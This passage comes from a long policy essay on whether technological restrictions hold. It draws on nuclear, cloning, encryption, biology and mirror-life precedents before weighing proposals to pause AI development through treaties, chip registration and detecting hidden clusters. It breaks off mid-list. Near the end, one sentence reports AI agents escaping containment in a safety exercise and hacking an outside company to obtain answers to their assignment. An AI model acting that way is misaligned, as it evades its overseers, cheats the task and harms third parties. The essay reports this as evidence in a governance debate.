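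Even an accurate count of successful restrictions would not give a success rate without the number of attempts. Twenty successes would be impressive out of 25 serious attempts, but not out of 2,000. To estimate a fair base rate, researchers would need to start from a list compiled for another purpose before the outcomes were known, such as every weapon proposed to an army in 1950. They would also need blind ratings of how much each builder stood to gain. They would have to count failed attempts at restriction as carefully as successful ones, and compare the restricted technologies with similar unrestricted ones.

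AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* addresses a related question. For it, Heninger searched a database of 135 technologies' costs and production, and 21 other case studies, for pauses with outside causes. This method avoids choosing cases because they are dramatic. But a database of production costs contains only things that somebody produced, so it can't include a technology that people gave up for good before producing it.

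A comparison is necessary because restraint can follow an attempt at restraint without being caused by it. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a set of case studies of protest, noted that a restriction adopted after protests might have been just as likely without them. The cases below have the same problem. This section includes them because they are well documented and often cited in this debate, so they can show how restrictions work and fail but can't supply a base rate.

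### Kennedy's 25 nuclear states

In March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four had them at the time, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen if such efforts failed, so the low count doesn't show that he was a bad forecaster. A cruder estimate, based on the early rate of spread, is also too high. Four countries built the bomb in the 18 years from 1945, or one every four and a half years. At that rate, 14 more would have built it by 2026, but only six have, including South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

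The share of nuclear weapons programmes that never produced a weapon can also be estimated. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 programmes, and ten states have built a weapon, so roughly 70% of the programmes never produced one. The total combines unequal cases, since a government that only considered a bomb gave up less than one that was halfway to building it.

Nuclear weapons offered a military advantage as large as any in history, so their limited spread is the hardest case for people who think restrictions always fail when the advantage is big enough. The restrictions were also unusually strong. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and nearly every country has joined it. Inspectors check that members aren't diverting nuclear material, and supplier countries control exports of nuclear equipment. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan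 to stop their weapons programmes, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large plant that is hard to hide.

But other things also kept the number of nuclear-armed states down. American protection gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea much of the security a bomb would have. Bombs are also expensive, and many countries had no enemy that justified the cost. Someone defending inevitability can reply that the protected states had a substitute, and that states without one, such as Pakistan and North Korea, built a bomb. That is a good reply, although Libya and Iraq had no such protection either and still failed to get the bomb.

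The treaty also restrained the spread of a weapon that already existed. Early attempts to control that weapon had failed. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own the dangerous parts of nuclear industry and the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from this failure, including that a plan which locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. It also cites a more hopeful reading by Zaidi and Dafoe, who see the years just after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race.

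### Cloned dogs and no cloned people

By January 1998, less than a year after the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep, nineteen European countries had signed a protocol against cloning human beings. Britain made it a crime in 2001. United Nations members never agreed on a treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration on a badly split vote. The United States has no federal law that specifically bans human cloning. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, there is no confirmed human clone.

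Weak demand may help explain why nobody has cloned a human, whether or not defenders of inevitability may exclude cloning as a counterexample. Grace lists human cloning and genetic modification as technologies that would make countries more competitive but that hardly any country pursues, even without an agreement among them. The competitive advantage is plausible for genetic modification but much harder to see for cloning. A government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait 25 years for the clone to grow up, and the clone might not like physics. The people who wanted clones soon were mostly a few infertile couples and grieving parents.

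Cloning people stayed technically difficult partly because ethical objections ruled out the experiments that might have made it easier. Early results in dogs were about as discouraging as those in monkeys. In 2005, a team in Seoul put 1,095 cloned dog embryos into 123 surrogate mothers, and only one puppy survived for long. But laboratories could keep trying until the success rate improved, and companies now clone pets for people who can pay tens of thousands of dollars. No hospital could do the same with 123 women, most of whom would miscarry.

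A similar norm failed once, in the related field of embryo editing. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for altering genes, and a court later sent him to prison. Editing an embryo takes little more than an ordinary fertility clinic and a few eggs, so one determined person could do it, whereas cloning a person would probably have required many people to work together in secret for a long time.

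### Encryption as a weapon of war

For decades the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. Americans could still legally write, sell and use it at home, but software companies wanted to sell abroad, and the rules gave them a reason to weaken their products. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty on AI, treats these rules as a precedent, but overstates their effect when it says they prevented the private sector from developing and using cryptography more broadly until 1996.

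In the mid-1990s, the international version of the Netscape web browser used 40-bit encryption keys, while the American version could use 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American version had 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many. In 1995, a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about a week, using spare time on about 120 computers.

US export controls on encryption failed in several ways. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters later printed the program's code as a book, since the rules didn't cover books, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American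 firms complained that they were losing sales for nothing. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in late 1996, and his administration dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

Barnett and colleagues are basically right about this case. Encryption offered a large advantage, because banks and shops cannot operate online without it, and one country's controls could not keep it from the rest of the world. The controls did not delay the technology much, but they did delay good security for some users. For several years, many people outside the United States used software that a hobbyist could break. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys and that attackers could exploit this.

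Most of the people who wanted the US encryption controls lifted were American. The government was restraining its own software industry to help its intelligence agencies, and it gave up after companies, courts and civil liberties groups pushed back, without any foreign military pressure.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Research pauses are easier to study than bans, since they start and stop on known dates. The most famous began in July 1974, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from cancer-causing viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria.

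The strict moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with a few experiments still off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976, so a cautious laboratory might have waited almost two years. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. This is understandable because only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders had signed the letter, and everyone expected to be allowed to resume soon.

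Nobody has properly measured how long the pause in recombinant DNA research delayed the technology, but it can't have been long. Scientists got bacteria to make a human hormone in 1977 and human insulin in 1978, and insulin from bacteria was on sale by 1982. Over the following years, the feared accidents didn't happen and the NIH relaxed most of its rules on the research.

The rules that followed the moratorium displaced more work than the moratorium itself. In 1976 and 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months. In 1978, a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert was racing to make human insulin, but American rules required extreme precautions for work with human genes. The team flew to Porton Down, a British military research site with a secure enough laboratory. Its rivals at Genentech, a new company in California, built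 the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. The guidelines restricted this method far less, and Genentech's side made human insulin first. The rules hardly slowed human insulin, but they may well have influenced who made it and how.

### Two pauses in influenza research

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Such gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, which in this case could make it more dangerous to people. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers announced in January 2012 that they would stop this work on H5N1 for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Both laboratories had published their results by then, so the pause delayed only further experiments.

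The government imposed the second pause. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked everyone else to stop voluntarily. The pause initially held up 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews. The two H5N1 teams did not get permission to resume until about 2019, so those lines of work stopped for more than four years.

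It is much harder to estimate how long the knowledge was delayed. The order applied only to American funding, so laboratories with other funding could continue, and there is no good estimate of how much work moved abroad. The definition of the restricted research was also disputed. Officials had to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous, and critics thought they allowed too many experiments.

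In 2024, the White House announced broader rules that were to start in May 2025. The day before they were due to take effect, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to write a replacement policy within 120 days. Over more than a decade, the United States has paused this research, allowed some of it and paused it again without settling whether it should happen.

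### Stem cells after 2001

The best measurement of a research restriction's effects comes from a milder case, the limit on US federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. These cells can turn into any tissue in the body, and scientists first isolated them in 1998 by destroying embryos. On 9 August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding to groups of cells, called lines, that already existed. He thought there were more than 60, but only about 20 turned out to be usable. Scientists could still make new lines with private or state money, and in 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on the field. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

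In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated the effect of the 2001 US restrictions on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. They compared American research in the field with foreign research, before and after 2001, and with work in areas that the restrictions didn't affect. American output fell 35% to 40% below what they would have expected without the restrictions. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. Scientists at elite American universities and Americans who worked with partners abroad drove the recovery.

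If output really was 35% to 40% too low for two years and then returned to its old path, American science lost the equivalent of 0.7 to 0.8 of a year's work, or about eight to ten months. The world lost less. If America had been producing 40% of the world's research in the field, which is an invented share, and nobody abroad had stepped in, the loss would have been under four months. (Papers are a rough measure, of course, and a missing paper might have been the important one.)

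Nearly all scientists obeyed the letter of the rule and looked for money elsewhere. Laboratories bought separate equipment to work on new lines without using anything the government had paid for. In Britain, Singapore and other countries, the work went on with public support.

From 2006, scientists learned to make similar cells without embryos, so the dispute mattered less to the field. Bush's policy can't explain much of this advance, because the method came from Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto, and Japan had its own strict rules on embryos. The policy may, however, have made Americans keener to adopt the method.

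### Is the call to stop work on mirror life holding?

The newest case, mirror bacteria, is still in progress. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Our immune systems might fail to stop it, as might the viruses and other microbes that normally kill bacteria, so it could spread largely unchecked.

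In December 2024, nearly 40 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. They asked funders to promise not to support such work and asked scientists to pause it, according to AAI (2025), an association of immunologists. JCVI, the research institute of some of the signatories, says several of them had previously hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. These signatories are unusually credible because they were giving up their own project.

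In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Chinese and European public funders had supported related work. These projects have since shrunk or ended, and several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life. Nautilus had to add a note to *What to Know About Mirror Life* explaining that some of the researchers had "hit the brakes". By July 2026, no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism (Ireland 2026, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*). As of November, nobody had made one (Glickstein 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*).

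Scientists have followed the call for two years, but this is weak evidence that it had any effect. RAND, which published the guide, thinks scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, so there would almost certainly be no mirror bacteria today even if nobody had objected. The change in funding is better evidence, because funding would probably have continued without the objections.

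People also disagree about what counts as work on mirror life. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. This seems to contradict Ireland, but it may refer only to work on the parts. Laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, and more such parts would make a whole organism cheaper and easier to build. Mirror molecules are also useful in themselves. For example, a mirror version of a drug can last longer in the body because our enzymes don't break it down.

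The debate over mirror life now centers on the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs much easier to manufacture, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* reports that Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is working to build one. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Zhu describes mirror organisms as far beyond present-day science, and he and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome but could accept one if no one ever put it into a cell. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, thinks the pursuit of mirror life isn't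 worth the risk.

Scientists could therefore obey the ban on the final step while completing nearly all the steps before it. Each completed step raises the hazard rate and makes it more likely that an outsider could complete the rest. Ireland's examples of such outsiders are a terrorist, a rogue state and a merely curious scientist.

There is still no formal moratorium on mirror life, although a UNESCO committee has recommended one. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described an international code of conduct as something to negotiate in the medium term. Diplomacy has gone fairly well since then. In 2026, an American security group and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that mirror organisms should never be created, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), and the British government promised to work on the risks. In October,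 advisers to the European Commission wrote in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* that the time to discuss stopping points is now.

Countries should find it relatively easy to agree not to make mirror bacteria, because a mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as any other. In stag hunt terms, a country would gain almost nothing by making one first, and the disaster would be enormous.

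### Lasting restraint and mere delay

| Case | Restriction | Advantage at stake | Result | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Treaty in force since 1970, with inspections and threats | Very large | Nine nuclear states, far fewer than Kennedy feared | Allies' protection, cost |
| Human cloning | National laws from the late 1990s, no global treaty | Small and slow | No confirmed clone | Technical difficulty, little demand |
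| US encryption exports | Munitions rules, mostly gone by 2000 | Large | Controls collapsed; many foreign users had weak security for years | None needed |
| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary, 7 months; formal guidelines after 23 months | Large, but not urgent | Full compliance, short delay | Few capable laboratories |
| H5N1 transmission | Voluntary, 1 year | Scientific, perhaps medical | Work resumed | The main results already existed |
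| Gain-of-function funding | US pause, 3 years and 2 months | Scientific, perhaps medical | Some projects stopped for over 4 years | Movement abroad unmeasured |
| Embryonic stem cells | US funding limit, 7½ years | Large in prospect | US output 35–40% low at first, then recovery | State and foreign money, a substitute from 2006 |
| Mirror life | Voluntary since December 2024 | Very small for whole organisms | No known projects | Probably 10 to 30 years away anyway |

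The restrictions that lasted were those on nuclear weapons and cloning, for different reasons. Hardly anybody wanted to break the rule against cloning. Some governments badly wanted nuclear weapons, but others kept spending money and threatening force to stop them. Restrictions that had neither weak demand nor this kind of enforcement were temporary. In the case of encryption software, American officials would not have used military force against a foreign software company, and they could not have found every copy of the encryption program PGP.

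Physical bottlenecks make a technology easier to restrict. Enriching uranium still takes a big plant and specialised machines after 80 years of progress, so inspectors have something to inspect, whereas copying a program costs nothing. Stem-cell research falls between the two because it needs skilled people and laboratories, but many countries have both. When one government limited its funding, the work moved elsewhere more than it stopped.

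The recombinant DNA moratorium achieved its aim. Berg and his colleagues wanted time to agree on safety rules, and they went back to work once they had them. The end of such a pause doesn't show that research can't be stopped, because nobody was trying to stop it permanently. But such pauses also give little encouragement to people who want a long or permanent halt, because a scientist will wait a year for a career's worth of experiments much more readily than give them up altogether.

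Some delays last because they keep a technology expensive. AI Impacts points out that technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them, so restricting use can also slow development. Suppose each doubling in the number of reactors cuts the cost of a new one by 20%. After six doublings, a reactor costs about 26% of what the first one did. If opponents stop construction after two doublings, the cost stays at 64%, and a government that later changes its mind will find reactors too expensive to be worth building. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power after about 1970.

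Taboos can be much more fragile. Climate scientists mostly avoided geoengineering for about three decades, until a prominent scientist publicly raised the subject in 2006. Within two years, according to AI Impacts, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. No physical obstacle had held the research back, so nothing had to be rebuilt once writing about the subject became respectable.

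None of these cases quite matches the one both sides would most like to have, in which every capable country permanently refused an unbuilt technology that people knew how to build and that would have given its first owner a quick and overwhelming advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours preparing to halt dangerous AI work, accepts that the closest precedents often involved modest short-term benefits. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that they would predict this. But their prediction is about whether people can forgo such a technology entirely, and the record on delay supports them less. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons still don't have them, and for some the delay has lasted more than half a century.

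## Whether a pause in AI research could hold

In March 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a later American bill, quotes the letter's terms. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

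A statement of October 2025, whose supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, went further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Marketing AI Institute reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected by asking how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. He thinks a ban would eventually need an official institution to build it, which would centralise the work under governments. The statement doesn't address his objection, although regulators could in principle let capabilities rise one step at a time and test each step before allowing the next.

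The most specific proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what training GPT-4 probably took. Members would register and monitor every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (the H100 was the leading AI chip of 2023) and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models.

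Campaigners made similar demands in 2026 with more urgency. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a treaty in June. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published in September, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In July, six writers, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a more moderate plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of them, Thomas Larsen, as wanting to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

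American legislators have introduced two relevant bills. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader ban, outlined in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Proposal | Who stops | What stops | How long, and what ends it |
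|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Statement, October 2025 | Everyone | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Member states, led by the US and China | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | Until development no longer carries unacceptable risks |
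| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Builders in the US | New large AI data centres | Until Congress passes safeguards |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Everyone under US law | Superintelligence; other advanced AI development | Superintelligence permanently; the rest until a new federal department has safety rules |
| Anthropic's waiting period, late 2026 | Anthropic | Using a new frontier model to improve later models | 14 days for each model |

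### One company, one country or a treaty

Whether "AI cannot be stopped" is true depends on which of these policies the speaker means. As a policy-resistance claim, it might mean that a given policy has at most a 10% chance of delaying AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, by more than two years. That is almost certainly true of Anthropic's waiting period but quite possibly false of the draft treaty.

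Anthropic's promise to delay some of its research shows how little a company will do alone. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also says that progress "will still seem fast". In a second essay, he promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would total 84 days, and Anthropic could still use its older models for research during them. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step.

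Companies have also promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" in such a case unless it had safeguards, and that Meta and Anthropic made similar commitments. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, its most dangerous rating, in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for ControlAI, cites a report that OpenAI had also broken up the team that makes these assessments. The company released a new model, Astra, the next month. Failing to rule out an ability isn't the same as finding it, but the episode suggests that a company can interpret its own threshold loosely when a rival is close behind.

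If one laboratory stops and its rivals don't, the technology arrives only slightly later, so company leaders tend to support a pause only if others join. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all endorsed its general direction within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. But Altman made clear that pacing doesn't mean stopping, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen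 Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown.

A national law could bind all American AI companies, including Meta. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty". The usual objection is that China would carry on. Amodei accepts this, and says democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead. If that lead were eight months (an invented figure), and American companies stopped completely while Chinese ones continued at the same speed, the world would get the technology eight months later, from China. The delay would be longer if Chinese laboratories depend on American research and chips. Legisletter's *S. 4214* says the data-centre bill would ban exports of chips and computers, which would extend the law's reach well beyond American territory.

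The Sanders–Casar bill also has a drafting problem, because its definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). So the permanent ban might cover a product already on sale, although Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. Companies could spend years in court over what it prohibits.

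Whether a treaty with inspections would work is a separate question from whether governments would sign it. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 26% chance to a US–China treaty that controls or monitors AI before 2030. If such a treaty had an even chance of delaying AGI by more than two years, the chance of getting both the treaty and the delay would be 13%. The true figure is probably lower, because a treaty could monitor AI without halting anything. Someone who says that AI can't be stopped may mean only that governments won't try, but that prediction about politics doesn't show that a treaty would fail if they did.

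### Chips, power and hidden laboratories

Perhaps a dozen companies can train a model close to the frontier, and nearly all are American or Chinese. Their supply chain has very few suppliers at some stages. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells, though China is trying to build its own. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers this concentration a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI.

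Big data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Colossus 2, the largest operating in September, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, which would use about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. Inspectors could find such a site from its power lines or its heat.

Sixteen H100s, by contrast, need only about 20 kilowatts and would fit in a cupboard. The draft treaty does not restrict clusters of that size because they are slow. Each chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and about 99 years to do the 2 × 10²⁵ that GPT-4 probably needed.

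The data-centre bill would work badly as a pause on AI research. It applies only to sites above 20 megawatts, and a site at that limit could power about 16,000 H100s, which could match GPT-4's training in 36 days. The bill also leaves existing data centres running. It isn't really designed as a research pause, since its sponsors are worried about jobs as well as dangerous AI.

Better methods are a more serious problem for any limit on chips because they reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. Carlsmith points out that research on methods is much harder to monitor or prevent than access to chips, so any chips that escape a treaty become more dangerous over time. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models fell by a factor of roughly three each year. The table shows what would happen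 to 16 hidden chips if that rate continued, and what would happen if a ban on research instead slowed it to a hypothetical factor of 1.3 a year.

| Years since the pause began | Time to train a GPT-4-level model, methods improving threefold a year | The same, improving 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 years | 99 years |
| 2 | 11 years | 59 years |
| 4 | 15 months | 35 years |
| 6 | 50 days | 21 years |

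GPT-4 is no longer frightening, but the same arithmetic applies to a more capable model and a larger hidden cluster. A treaty that limited only chips might hold for a few years. Slowing research as well might extend that to decades, but it would mean restricting what people may study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

Companies increasingly use AI agents to do research, and agents need chips, so regulators could also slow down work on methods by limiting computing power. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the computing power that companies devote to internal research, and argues that six-month training pauses and data-centre moratoriums have significant downsides. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers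 and at least 25% for safety research that they publish in full. That would leave at most 5% for secret work on better models. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check these percentages. They wouldn't have to decide what counts as genuine safety research, since everyone could read the results.

Starting early would make all of this easier. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If 1% of new chips went missing each year, the chips lost two years from now would have about six times the computing power of those lost this year.

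### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, no government agreed to pause AI research, although several agreed to talk about its risks. At the United Nations in September, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington the same week. Afterwards the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

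The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That principle is compatible with a pause and with almost any other policy.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

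More than 70 members of Parliament asked Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A British ban would delay the technology very little by itself. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, describes it as a first step towards a coalition of states, and argues that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes much the same argument. This argument holds if leaders believe that superintelligence would escape its owner's control. But a leader who expects whoever builds it first to keep control has a strong reason to race, and Trump's remarks at the United Nations suggest that he expects this.

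The Sanders–Casar bill faced long odds in Congress in September, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The Democrats' win in November's midterm elections may help the bill a little, but Trump could still veto it.

### Is AI different from the precedents?

People can accept that Grace's list contains valuable technologies that societies did slow down, and still think AI is different. Their best argument is that pausing AI would combine three difficulties. Scientists don't agree that AI threatens humanity, and there is no example of the danger as plain as a nuclear explosion. Stopping AI research would be very expensive. Many countries would also have to act together quickly. Most of the precedents involved one or two of these difficulties, but it is hard to find one that involved all three.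 Recombinant DNA research, for example, needed fast action, but only from a few laboratories and at little cost.

The lack of agreement is probably the most important of the three, because governments can act quickly and at great expense when they are convinced of a danger. In the spring of 2020, most of them closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of COVID-19, and world output fell by about 3% that year. But large numbers of people were already dying, and most people expected the closures to be temporary. In 1987, only two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the layer. But companies could develop substitutes at moderate cost.

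Opinion about AI is already changing. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits, and legislators quoted him within hours, according to *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026). These events don't establish a scientific consensus, and escaping a test is far less serious than threatening humanity. But the case for a pause could still win, even though it hasn't so far.

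What people would lose in a pause depends on what governments stop. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026) warns that a ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower prices. These are mostly gains that people don't have yet, and voters usually fight much harder to keep something they already use. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), a plea to AI researchers to quit the most dangerous work, points out that businesses have barely begun to use today's models. But investors have paid for future models, and would lose a great deal even if every existing product stayed on sale.

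Coordinating quickly may be the hardest problem to solve, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first nuclear test. If each of the three difficulties had an independent 50% chance of easing in time, the chance of all three easing would be one in eight. They probably aren't independent, because a major accident would make people take the danger more seriously, accept higher costs and expect other countries to cooperate. That would make the combined chance higher than one in eight, but a pause may then depend on an accident bad enough to alarm governments and mild enough to leave them time to act.

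### Building the brakes

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for "building the brakes", or preparing to pause even before governments agree that a pause is necessary. Governments could, for example, register chips and train inspectors now, then decide later whether to pause. He criticises opponents who admit that humanity might need a slowdown to survive but don't want the ability to carry one out. This is a good argument for preparation, because a register of chips costs little compared with a halt and would take years to set up if governments waited for an emergency.

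Carlsmith is only moderately hopeful about the results. He is fairly pessimistic about both national regulation and international agreements, though less so about national regulation. He thinks halting all progress ("red-lighting") is easier than letting safety research continue and approving new capabilities once they are safe ("green-lighting"). Countries that jointly evaluated a new system might have to share the methods behind it, and a shared institution could concentrate power. A simple halt avoids these problems at first, but if some work continues outside it, the participating countries may soon need a way to approve safer systems. He also worries that a badly designed pause could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

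Several developments before about 2030 would make a lasting pause look more feasible:

- The United States and China let each other's inspectors count chips in their largest data centres.
- A leading company halts a training run for six months or more on safety grounds while a close rival continues.
- Inspectors or intelligence agencies find an illegal cluster within a few months, and its government shuts it down.

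Others would count against it:

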